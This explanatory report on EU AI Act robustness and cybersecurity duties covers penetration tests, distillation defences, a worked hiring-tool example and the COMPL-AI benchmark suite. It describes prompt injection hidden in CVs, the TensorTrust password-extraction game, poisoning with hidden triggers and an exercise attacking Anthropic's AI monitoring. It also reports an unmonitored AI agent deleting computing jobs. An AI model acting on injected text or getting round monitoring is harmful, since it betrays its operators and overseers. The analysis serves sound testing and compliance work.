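In a penetration test, specialists try to break into particular systems with the owner's permission. If they get in, the developer has found a real weakness and can fix it, but a failed attempt shows only that these specialists found no way into these systems in the time they had. Capable states know of software flaws that nobody else does, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the systems could withstand an attack by one of them. Google's framework mentions that the company's security infrastructure undergoes penetration tests, but gives no results.

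In a mock attack, a team is given a goal, such as copying the weights, and chooses its own route. It might combine a phishing email with a visit to the office. The team also finds out whether the defenders notice. Security staff call this red-teaming, a term that model testers also use for jailbreak attempts, but here the target is the company. At RAND's level 3, the team has ample money, sees the designs and code, and also tries what an insider could do, but it can't blackmail an engineer or spend years on preparation. If the team fails, that is evidence that the company can resist attackers of similar strength, but not that it can resist an intelligence service.

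Independent reviewers examine how a developer has set up its security and whether the controls work as described. They may find weaknesses that mock attackers didn't try to exploit, such as a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less secure server. The quality of a review is limited by the reviewers' access, and the next change to the network can make it out of date. Any available report of such a review goes into the signatory's Model Report, as do the outside evaluators' reports.

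Access logs can provide evidence of real attacks. A reviewer can compare the list of people who opened the weights with the list of those who had approval, and look for unusual transfers. But an attacker who avoids the logging leaves no record, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Anthropic's risk report describes a small example of such a gap, in which an AI agent that the company's monitoring did not cover deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was an accident but can't confirm it, because it has no record to check. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

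### A well-guarded model can be easy to fool

Most results of these security tests would be the same if the developer replaced the weights with a file of random numbers.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine and employees talked it into steep discounts. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters gave away a PlayStation and lost more than $1,000. The model was safe from theft, but people who were allowed to talk to it could interfere with the system built on it without breaking into Anthropic's servers.

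They find that the Act pays relatively little attention to the malicious misuse of agents, while the Code demands extensive measures for misuse prevention and cybersecurity. The Code covers these in separate commitments. Commitment 5 requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and Commitment 6 requires protection from theft. A good penetration test result doesn't show that a developer meets Commitment 5, or that a firm's exam-marking program meets Article 15 of the Act.

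Anthropic's risk report describes a more serious case. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's human-feedback contractors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. About 50,000 people had this access, and the fault that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. This could have happened even if the company's weight storage had passed every penetration test.

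RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Jailbreak testing would not have prevented those leaks.

### Where one result can serve two duties

Protection against theft overlaps with robustness in some places, including the model's interface. RAND's list of attacks includes prompts that make a server run the attacker's code, which could then reach the weights. RAND's scale therefore includes a few measures for the model itself, such as adversarial training at level 2 and the detection of adversarial inputs at level 3. A test that gives a model malicious documents and checks whether it runs code outside its sandbox provides evidence about both theft and manipulation. The firm with the marking program could also use this evidence, but only if its program runs in the same environment. If the firm connects the model to its own servers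 and tools, it has to repeat the test there.

Poisoned training data can also matter for both duties. The Code requires checks for tampering, and Article 15(5) requires measures against data poisoning in high-risk systems where appropriate. If the developer shared its record of these checks, the firm could use it as evidence. RAND leaves poisoning out because it is less likely to be part of a theft, but Google lists tamper checks among the possible measures for level 2+. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate all outside data until both software and people have screened it. They also warn that no known method reliably detects adversarial content from a sophisticated attacker, so a check that finds nothing is weak evidence for either duty.

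The third overlap is copying a model through its outputs. In model extraction, an attacker uses the model's answers to work out its weights. In distillation, the attacker trains another model on the answers to give it similar abilities. RAND treats both as attacks on the weights, although the attacker may be a paying customer who never enters the developer's network. It is less clear whether Commitment 6 covers distillation, because the commitment concerns unauthorised access and model theft, and a distiller may have legitimate access and takes no file. Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek have already been accused of copying Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

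Anthropic tests its defences against distillation by training other models on its own models' outputs. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an attack counts as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more conversations and a model trained on them becomes materially better at high-risk tasks. To prevent this, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and paraphrases much of the text it writes between tool uses. In the tests, these measures clearly reduced what the trained models learned about coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass and expects that closing off routes like distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

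This result would be of little use to the marking firm. Article 15(5) does mention confidentiality attacks, but the firm needs to know whether a pupil could extract the marking instructions or other pupils' essays, whereas Anthropic measures how much a rival developer would gain. The defence may even hinder the firm, because it sees only a summary of the model's reasoning when it wants to know why an essay got a low mark.

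### When anyone can download the weights

Commitment 6 ends once a developer has published a model's weights, because protecting individual copies then serves no purpose. It applies until publication, even if the developer has always planned an open release. Without this protection, a thief could take the weights during training and release them before the developer had finished assessing the risks.

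The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one openly available model, since a thief would gain little from it. One company's open release can therefore end another company's duty under the Code. A model that only equals an open one isn't exempt. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but even if that is right, Anthropic would still have to guard Mythos 5. Commitment 6 doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at hacking and the other at biology. Article 55(1)(d) contains no exemption for weaker models, so a company that hasn't signed the Code would have to argue that little or no protection is "adequate" for its model.

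The other duties in Article 55 (evaluation and adversarial testing, risk mitigation, and incident reporting) continue after an open release. But the developer has to do more of the work before release, because it can't recall files that people have downloaded. The Code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, which is hard to achieve when anyone can try to remove the trained refusals. One option in the Code is to keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually as experience with the model grows.

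A firm that builds its marking program on an open model needn't worry about theft of the original weights, but pupils can still hide instructions in their essays. The firm also has to make sure the copy it downloaded is genuine, since Article 15(5) covers tampering with pre-trained components.

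## A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that reads CVs and picks the applicants a recruiter should see. Instead of training its own model, the company sends each CV to a large developer's general-purpose model through an online interface and gets back a score. The tool is a high-risk system because it sorts job applications, so the company, as its provider, must make it meet Article 15 from 2 December 2027. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, that article concerns how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, not whether someone can steal the model.

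Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined such a tool with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The tool extracts the text of the CVs and the job description, turns it into numbers that it can compare, scores the applicants and ranks them in a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. A language model can do several of these steps at once, but a mistake at any step makes the whole tool less accurate. For example, if the software reads a two-column CV straight across the page, it garbles the applicant's history before the model scores it.

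The paper turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions, 58 of them on Article 15. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tried the checklist on a working tool, so it shows what evidence a company would need but not whether any company can produce it.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the tool's lifecycle, but gives no number. Recital 74 ties the level to the tool's purpose and the state of the art, so the company has to choose a level and justify it. An obvious comparison is with the recruiters who would otherwise sort the CVs by hand.

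To test the tool, the company takes 500 past applications and has experienced recruiters mark each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. (All numbers for this tool are illustrative.) The tool makes the same decision as the recruiters in 460 cases, so it is 92 per cent accurate. A different 500 applications would give a slightly different figure. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of applications. Here the margin is about 2.4 points, so the accuracy is roughly between 89.6 and 94.4 per cent. If the company had set a minimum of 90 per cent, it couldn't rule out that the tool falls short.

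The margin of error covers only chance differences in which CVs were sampled. If all 500 came from one hospital, the result is weak evidence of how the tool would handle applicants to a bank. Recruiters also disagree, and if two of them differ on 60 of the 500 CVs, the tool's accuracy depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct. The test measures agreement with recruiters' judgements, including any prejudices in them, and nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

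Article 15(3) requires the company to declare the tool's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The percentage of correct decisions can be a misleading metric. Suppose the recruiters marked 100 of the 500 applicants as suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be 80 per cent accurate. The company's tool made 40 mistakes, so it was 92 per cent accurate, whichever kind of mistakes they were. If all 40 were suitable applicants whom it rejected, it found only 60 of the 100. If all 40 were unsuitable applicants whom it let through, it found all 100 and gave the recruiters 40 extra CVs to read.

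The tool's recall is the share of suitable applicants it finds, and its precision is the share of its picks who are suitable. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, explain that the right metric depends on which mistakes do more harm. A video filter for children needs high precision, even if it blocks some harmless videos, while a shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alarms in exchange for higher recall. For a job applicant, a wrongful rejection is the worse mistake, so instructions that gave only the overall accuracy would leave out recall, the figure that matters most to applicants.

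Article 13 adds that the instructions must, when appropriate, give the tool's performance for particular groups of people. A test on 500 CVs is too small for this. Suppose 50 of the applicants are over 55. At an accuracy of 92 per cent, the margin for this group is about 7.5 points. (The simple formula is also unreliable for so few CVs. The Wilson method, which handles small samples better, gives a range of about 81 to 97 per cent.) Suppose the tool is right about 43 of these 50 applicants and 417 of the other 450. The gap between the groups is 6.7 points, with a margin of about 9.9 points. The tool may well treat older applicants worse, but this test can't establish it. If the company tested the tool on 500 older applicants and found the same gap, the margin would be about 3.9 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

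*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires auditors to check that the test data include enough cases from each relevant group. If they don't, the auditor must state how the shortage limits the conclusion.

Article 15(2), on benchmarks, places a duty on the Commission, not the company. If no recognised benchmark exists for a hiring tool, the company has to justify its own test set. General language-model benchmarks can't replace that test set because they don't test the company's CV-reading software, its instructions to the model or its cut-off score.

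### The same applicant in different words

Article 15(4) requires the tool to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in particular those that arise from its interaction with people. Since people describe the same career in many ways, a simple test is to reword the 500 CVs without changing the facts and count how many decisions change. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish changes to characters, words and sentences, which for a CV could be typing errors, synonyms and a chattier style. A person should check a sample of the reworded CVs, because a version that accidentally drops a qualification ought to get a different decision.

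Suppose 30 decisions change, which is 6 per cent, with a margin of about 2.1 points. The new decision agrees with the recruiters in 16 of these cases and disagrees in the other 14, so the tool's accuracy rises slightly, from 92 to 92.4 per cent. Nolte and colleagues explain that robustness in machine learning often means how much accuracy a model loses when its inputs change. By that measure the tool has no problem, but 30 people got a different decision because of their writing style. The company should report both the change in accuracy and the share of decisions that changed.

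It should also run the original CVs a second time, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. If 12 decisions change on the second run, rewording accounts for perhaps 18 of the 30 changes seen with the reworded CVs.

This kind of test, which researchers call metamorphic testing, does not require a recruiter to judge the CVs. The company only has to check whether two decisions match, so it can run the test on thousands of CVs, including many from the small groups for which it lacks marked examples. The test shows whether the tool treats older applicants less consistently, but not whether it judges them less accurately.

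Other faults have nothing to do with wording. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links this part of the law to stress tests, drift checks and deliberate fault injection. For a stress test, the company could submit 10,000 applications in the hour before a deadline. To detect drift, it could compare this year's CVs with those in its test set and retest the tool if applicants have started to write differently, for example because they now use AI. To inject a fault, it could cut the connection to the model while the tool is processing 200 CVs, then count how many applicants the tool has lost or rejected by default. Article 15(4) mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A sensible fail-safe would send any unscored CV to a recruiter.

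The paragraph's last requirement concerns systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Their provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. A tool with a fixed model and fixed instructions doesn't learn. But the company might regularly add newly hired applicants to the instructions as examples of good candidates. Recruiters hire from the applicants that the tool has picked, so the tool would help to choose its own examples, and a group that it underrates would gradually disappear from them. (It is debatable whether new examples count as learning in the legal sense, but the effect is the same.)

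The company can test for a loop with invented applicants. If career changers make up 10 per cent of the shortlist in the first round and 6 per cent in the fifth, despite being equally well qualified, the examples are probably making the tool less fair. Once employers are using the tool, the company can also ask them to review a random 5 per cent of the rejected CVs without seeing the tool's decision. This shows how many good applicants the tool is missing, which the normal hiring process would not reveal.

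### The attacks that Article 15 names

Article 15(5) deals with deliberate interference. It lists several kinds of attack or weakness specific to AI, and each could affect the hiring tool.

| Named in Article 15(5) | Example for the hiring tool | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone slips doctored CVs into the tool's examples of good candidates | Plant doctored CVs in a copy of the examples; see whether the checks catch them and how much the ranking changes |
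| Model poisoning | A free, pre-trained component for reading CVs contains a hidden trigger | Compare the file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's; add odd phrases to CVs and look for jumps in the score |
| Adversarial examples | An applicant words or formats a CV to trick the tool into a higher score | Have testers edit 100 rejected CVs without adding real qualifications; count how many then pass |
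| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider extracts other applicants' data | Store an invented applicant with a unique phone number; try to make the tool reveal it |
| Model flaws | Unclear, because the Act doesn't define the term | Repeat failures that other users have reported for the same model |

Some of these tests are much weaker than others. A matching fingerprint shows that the company has the publisher's file, but not that the publisher's file is clean. The company can't check a fingerprint for the main model, because it doesn't have the file. It can still search for triggers by adding odd phrases to CVs, but it will only find a trigger that its testers happen to try. The company largely has to trust the developer about whether the model itself has been poisoned.

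The company can use the same CVs and much of the same software for the rewording test and the test for adversarial examples, but it needs a separate result from each. An honest applicant submits one version of a CV, whereas an attacker can try fifty and keep the one that works, perhaps with instructions to the model hidden in white text (a form of prompt injection). A tool that changes its decision on 6 per cent of randomly reworded CVs might let through 40 of the 100 that testers have edited to get past it. The 6 per cent figure is evidence of robustness, and the 40 out of 100 is evidence of cybersecurity. The company also has to decide which edits count as manipulation, since polishing a CV with a chatbot isn't an attack.

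Article 15(5) requires the company to keep attackers out and, where appropriate, to be able to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. An attack success rate does not measure those last three abilities. To test them, the company could run a drill in which a colleague secretly feeds doctored CVs into the tool, and measure how long the staff take to notice and whether they can find every applicant whose ranking was wrong as a result.

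### What the model's developer has to pass on

Article 53 requires the model's developer to give the company the information in Annex XII, which includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the maximum input length, and the type and origin of the training data. Punzi and colleagues describe this information as high-level. Annex XI requires a more detailed account of the training and the reasons for design choices, but the developer has to give that only to the AI Office and national authorities. The documentation form in the Code of Practice largely follows the same division.

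The company can use some of this directly. The maximum input length shows whether a professor's 30-page CV will fit, and the origin of the training data may suggest which languages need extra testing. But Annex XII doesn't require the developer to supply test scores, and even excellent scores wouldn't establish that the hiring tool is accurate, because accuracy depends on the intended purpose. The same model could be good at sorting applications from nurses and bad at sorting those from software engineers. Accuracy also depends on the company's cut-off score, which the developer doesn't know. Raising it from 60 to 70 would change the tool's accuracy without any change to the model.

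The company therefore has to measure its finished tool's accuracy, performance by group, sensitivity to rewording and resistance to attack. It needs the developer to tell it what it can't find out from outside, such as whether anyone checked the training data for tampering, which weaknesses the developer knows about and when the model will change.

The company can ask for these things in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the two companies. It can cite Recital 101, under which providers like it need a "good understanding" of the model, but it may be negotiating with one of the largest companies in the world. The AI Office can recommend model contract terms, which would help a small company know what to ask for, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not published any. They mention sample clauses from other bodies, including a set for public procurement, as a starting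 point.

The developer might also refuse to support hiring tools. Punzi and colleagues argue that developers should state clearly whether, and under what conditions, their model suits high-risk uses. Draft Commission guidance gives developers a reason to rule such uses out. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the draft covers providers of multi-purpose systems, including interfaces to language models, and the high-risk duties will apply to them too unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. If developers exclude these uses, the company may find that the terms of the best models forbid its product.

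An open model would solve some of these problems. The company could keep its own copy, study how individual parts of a CV affect the score and decide when to change versions. It still couldn't fully explain the model's decisions, because access to the weights doesn't make them easy to interpret. It might also receive less documentation from the provider, because the exemption for openly released models covers the Annex XII information.

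### When the model changes without notice

A test result applies to the model version the company tested. If the developer replaces that version behind the same interface, the tool may score applicants differently even though the company has changed nothing. Punzi and colleagues treat both this and interface outages as Article 15(4) problems, and suggest version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual outputs.

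Many developers let customers request a particular dated version, and the company should do so and record the version with every decision. But developers eventually withdraw old versions, and they may change filters or other software around the model without changing the model's name. So the company should also run a fixed set of CVs through the tool regularly, perhaps every night.

Suppose the accuracy on the 500 CVs drops from 92 to 90 per cent overnight. Each figure has a margin of error of more than two points, so the company can't rule out chance from these figures alone, but it can compare the individual decisions because the CVs are the same both times. If 12 correct decisions have become wrong and only 2 wrong ones have become correct, the drop is unlikely to be chance. If 25 have become wrong and 15 have become correct, chance could explain the drop. But 40 decisions have then changed,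 far more than the 12 that change on a plain repeat, so something about the model is probably different, which the accuracy figure alone might not show.

An update can also have legal consequences. Before it sells the tool, the company must carry out a conformity assessment showing that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. If a later change affects compliance and the company didn't plan for it in that assessment, the change counts as a substantial modification and the company must assess the tool again. The company can plan for updates that the developer announces, but an unannounced one could leave it selling a tool that no longer matches its paperwork. Owotogbe and colleagues would require a new assessment after every important change to the model, which the company can only do if it knows about the change. Advance notice of updates is therefore probably the most valuable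 thing the company can get into the written agreement.

### "Appropriate", "consistent" and other vague words

Nolte and colleagues criticise several terms in Article 15 as too vague to apply. The Act doesn't specify what level is "appropriate", how steady performance must be to count as consistent, or what the "lifecycle" of a system covers. It lists "model flaws" among attacks, although a flaw is not an attack and almost any weakness could count as a flaw. For the hiring tool, this leaves it unclear whether performance is consistent if 6 per cent of decisions change with the wording, and whether the lifecycle ends when the company stops selling the tool or when the last employer stops using it.

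Tamponi and colleagues similarly complain that Article 15 sets goals for robustness without metrics or thresholds. They argue that no general definition could supply these, because robustness always means that a particular aspect of performance remains stable under a particular change. They compare two systems that use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from China and tested it on images from the United States. Both groups were testing robustness, but neither test would have been much use for the other system.

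This is a good argument for detailed guidance, but it also explains why the legislators left the numbers out. The same article has to work for hiring tools, exam marking and surgical robots, and any single threshold would be absurd for some of them. Tamponi and colleagues accept that a general law needs general wording. They propose to supply the detail through layered technical standards, in which common principles lead to specific rules for each field, and through a public collection of test methods that providers can add to as the technology changes. They expect the standards now in preparation to contain too little detail.

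The checklist by Punzi and colleagues doesn't fill the gap either. One of its questions is which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness. The question is a useful reminder, but the company has to supply the answer and justify it.

Owotogbe and colleagues come closer to an answer, from the auditor's point of view. They derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit from 74 earlier studies, including the one by Nolte and colleagues, and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate the requirements. Under them, a claim that a system is robust needs an audit that states which system it covers, what behaviour must remain stable, under which changes, how the testers measure it and what result is acceptable.

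For the hiring tool, such a claim could be that no more than 5 per cent of decisions change when someone rewords an English-language CV for an office job without altering the facts. A result of 6 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.1 points, doesn't support the claim, although the true rate might still be within the limit. If the company had claimed only that its tool was "appropriately robust", no result could have contradicted it.

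Respondents agreed with the requirements in 81 per cent of their ratings. But only about 8 per cent of the people invited to the survey replied, and those with an interest in audits were probably more likely to do so. Owotogbe and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the requirements work in real audits. They added the requirement most relevant to the hiring tool after the survey, when two respondents pointed out that the list neglected components from other companies, so it has the least support. Under this 44th requirement, an audit must identify the outside models a system depends on and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. An auditor of the hiring tool would have to write that nobody could examine the model itself.

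The requirements still don't determine whether 5 per cent is an acceptable limit, so the company chooses it. Providers of hiring tools normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the limit before the tool goes on sale. An authority may later decide that it was too lenient. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

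## COMPL-AI: one benchmark suite for many legal requirements

The company with the hiring tool has to design its own tests, because Article 15 doesn't name any. In October 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published a ready-made set of tests for language models in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024). They restated the AI Act's requirements as measurable properties of a model and looked for existing benchmarks for each. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different people can test different models in the same way.) Nobody had matched the Act's requirements to benchmarks in such detail before, and the software is free to use.

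### From principle to score

COMPL-AI starts from six ethical principles in Recital 27 of the Act, one of which is technical robustness and safety. Guldimann and colleagues collected the articles that bear on this principle and derived three technical requirements: robustness and predictability, cyberattack resilience, and corrigibility, which means that people can easily correct or reverse a result. They chose benchmarks for each requirement where they could find any. Each benchmark produces a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. A requirement's score is the average of its benchmark scores, and the principle's score is the average of its requirement scores.

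COMPL-AI uses unweighted averages because the EU AI Act doesn't rank its requirements. But averaging lets a high score on one requirement offset a low score on another, even though a company can't make up for breaching one legal duty by doing very well on another.

COMPL-AI tags each requirement to show whether it applies to all general-purpose models, only to those with systemic risk, or to high-risk systems. Users have to work out for themselves which tags apply. Robustness and cyberattack resilience each have two tags, one for high-risk systems and one for models with systemic risk. COMPL-AI therefore runs the same tests and gives the same score whether the user wants evidence for Article 15 or for Article 55.

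For robustness, the paper cites Article 15's rules on accuracy and resilience to errors, and the adversarial testing duty in Article 55(1)(a). For cyberattack resilience, it cites Article 15(5) on attacks and Article 55(1)(d) on protecting the model and its infrastructure. COMPL-AI tests only the model, not the product or data centre around it, so the researchers narrowed both cybersecurity duties to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

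### One password game for two articles

TensorTrust, one of the two benchmarks for cyberattack resilience, comes from an online game. Some players wrote instructions telling a model to answer "access granted" only to someone who entered a secret password, and never to reveal the password. Other players tried to trick the model. The game produced about 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences.

COMPL-AI sends attacks from this collection to the model as if a user had typed them into a chat. An attack succeeds if the model grants access without the password or gives the password away. The score is the share of attacks that fail. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.657, so about one attack in three worked. The other benchmark, LLM RuLES, puts the model in 14 scenarios with fixed rules, such as refereeing a game of rock-paper-scissors, and counts the test cases in which it follows every rule. GPT-4 Turbo scored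 0.88. The two results gave it an overall score of 0.77 for cyberattack resilience.

For the hiring company, the TensorTrust game resembles two of the dangers in Article 15(5): someone could change the tool's output or extract confidential data. But the attacker in the game types directly into the chat, while a dishonest applicant hides text in a CV, which the company's software passes to the model along with its own instructions. The company may also have filters that the game leaves out. It could reasonably use TensorTrust scores to choose between two models, but it would still have to test the finished tool with doctored CVs to find out how many get through.

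The score is much weaker evidence for Article 55(1)(d). That duty is mainly about theft, which the game doesn't test. Recital 115 gives the mapping some support, but the score would fit better under the adversarial testing duty in point (a). Even there it would be limited evidence, because that testing is meant to find systemic risks, and leaking an invented password isn't one. The Code of Practice also calls for testers to match the skill of real attackers, which a fixed list of old prompts can't do.

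A developer and a hiring company can share the cost of running TensorTrust. The developer could then cite the result as a small part of its adversarial testing, and the hiring company could cite it as a reason for choosing the model.

### What twelve models scored in 2024

Guldimann and colleagues tested nine open and three closed models, all now long out of date. The table shows some of the scores.

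| Model | Capabilities | Robustness and predictability | Cyberattack resilience | Fairness | Admits to being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
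| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Yi-34B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The older small models did worst on robustness, and no model did well on fairness. Good general ability didn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Mixtral, for example, was only slightly less capable than Llama 3-70B but scored about half as high on cyberattack resilience. Oddly, Yi-34B denied being human only 36 per cent of the time when asked 74 yes-or-no questions on the subject, some of them misleading.

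Some of the differences in scores come from missing tests. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.90 for robustness and Claude 3 Opus scores 0.81, but GPT-4 Turbo's score is an average of five benchmarks, while the researchers had results for Claude on only two. On those two, the models' averages are almost equal, at 0.825 and 0.815.

The overall ranking also depends on the averaging method. Averaging across the principles puts Yi-34B ahead of Mixtral, 0.75 to 0.74, while averaging across the individual requirements puts Mixtral ahead, 0.69 to 0.68. The researchers say they didn't intend to rank the models.

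### Requirements without a usable test

The researchers had no usable test for several requirements. They found no benchmark for corrigibility and no reliable way to measure whether a model's explanations of its answers are true. They had a test for bias and toxicity in training data but couldn't use it, because the developers hadn't published the data. They derived no test from the principle of human oversight, because it concerns how people use a system.

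Scores for other requirements are less informative. All twelve models scored a perfect 1.00 on protecting personal data. The test gives the model a person's name and checks whether it completes the matching email address. But the researchers didn't know which addresses each model had seen in training, so they used names from a public collection of text. A model that had memorised thousands of other addresses would still pass. The copyright test, on which every model scored between 0.98 and 1.00, has the same weakness because it checks only certain popular books. Guldimann and colleagues call both benchmarks largely ineffective.

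Every model scored 0 for traceability because none had a built-in watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-made.

The paper's bluntest legal finding did not come from the benchmarks. It found that no popular model complied even with the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers published too little about their training and data. (The duties on models did not yet apply.)

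### Why a good score doesn't show compliance

Guldimann and colleagues write that COMPL-AI isn't official auditing software and that nobody can turn its scores into firm statements about compliance until there are concrete standards. They chose breadth over depth, with only a few benchmarks per requirement, and accept that the suite inherits the faults of those benchmarks.

These faults are easiest to see in the robustness tests. In one, the researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and altered them in ten ways, such as adding typing errors or replacing words with synonyms. The score is the accuracy on the altered questions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Mistral-7B answered only 59 per cent of the full MMLU test correctly but scored 0.98 for robustness because the alterations barely changed its accuracy, and a model that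 guessed every answer would score about 1 for the same reason.

The formula also compares totals, so it misses changes in individual answers. The hiring tool would score as perfectly robust even though rewording the CVs changed 30 of its decisions.

This benchmark was also already saturated in 2024. All eleven models tested on it scored between 0.94 and 1.00, so the scores barely distinguished good models from bad ones.

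Another robustness test asks for forecasts of something that can only go up or only go down, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by five future dates. The software calculates the rank correlation ρ between the dates and the forecasts, which is 1 if the forecasts are in perfect order and around 0 on average if the order is random. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, so forecasts in random order score about 0.5 on average. Llama 2-13B scored 0.57, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14, barely better than chance.

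In two further tests, the model sees a question with its correct answer, then a slightly changed version for which the opposite answer is correct. Guessing at random would score about 0.5. Mistral-7B scored 0.12 on one test and 0.283 on the other, presumably because it often repeated the answer it had just seen. A company that gives a model worked examples would want to know about this weakness. But an average that combines these tests with the MMLU test, where guessing earns full marks, isn't very useful evidence.

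A model may also get a good score because the questions were in its training data. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, whose developer confirmed training it on data from two mathematics benchmarks. It also cites research showing that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect general ability rather than any safety measure. COMPL-AI's results fit this, since the two most capable models also had the best scores for robustness and cyberattack resilience.

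Even a sound benchmark with secret questions would not test a model for its intended purpose. The capability tests in COMPL-AI cover general knowledge, school science, common sense, truthfulness and programming, but not specific uses such as reading CVs.

A bad score can be more informative than a good one. In the password game, 69 per cent of the attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded. If the hiring company built its tool on that model without further protection, it would have trouble arguing that the tool resists manipulation. A good score on the same attacks would not show how the model handles new ones.

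### The risks that common benchmarks miss

Prandi and colleagues compared common benchmarks with the Code of Practice's list of abilities and tendencies that may create systemic risk. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, three of which are also in COMPL-AI, and had a language model judge which items on the Code's list each question tests. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent were about unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

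The zeros depend partly on the choice of benchmarks. The six consist mostly of exam-style questions, which are not meant to test whether a model can copy itself, and specialised tests for such abilities exist. But developers cite several of the six in their reports, so the zeros are a good reason not to accept familiar benchmark scores as an assessment of systemic risk. *AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews the literature and sets out nine challenges for benchmarking, though it still describes benchmarks as an essential tool.

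### What has become of COMPL-AI

When COMPL-AI came out, INSAIT offered it to the working groups on general-purpose models as a possible starting point. The final Code made none of COMPL-AI's benchmarks mandatory.

INSAIT, which helped create COMPL-AI, later announced that it and LatticeFlow had found "significant compliance gaps" in smaller models distilled from those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But according to the COMPL-AI paper, scores can't establish such gaps. Also, unless these small models carry systemic risk, a low score for robustness or cybersecurity can't be a breach by their developer.

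The developers have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the project's software page, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*. They are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or have leaked into training data, and they plan to cover the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They have added harder tests of knowledge and programming, and the robustness test now uses a harder version of MMLU. The tests for privacy, copyright and watermarks are no longer listed. The developers warn that old and new scores aren't comparable, even for benchmarks with the same name, because the scoring has changed. As of September 2025, the public results page, LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board*, had not changed for about nine months.

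Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) address the Code directly in a newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four fixed risks and ran them on 18 models. The original questions don't count towards the score because they may have leaked. Instead, the researchers reword each question, change its tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the question in an invented work setting with documents and an earlier conversation.

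Rewording and the other small changes made little difference. Every model's average stayed within about 3.5 points (out of 100) of its result on the original questions. The invented settings had a larger effect, lowering DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 72 to 52 and raising Claude Haiku 4.5's from 87 to 93. A developer that tested only without those settings would have missed both changes.

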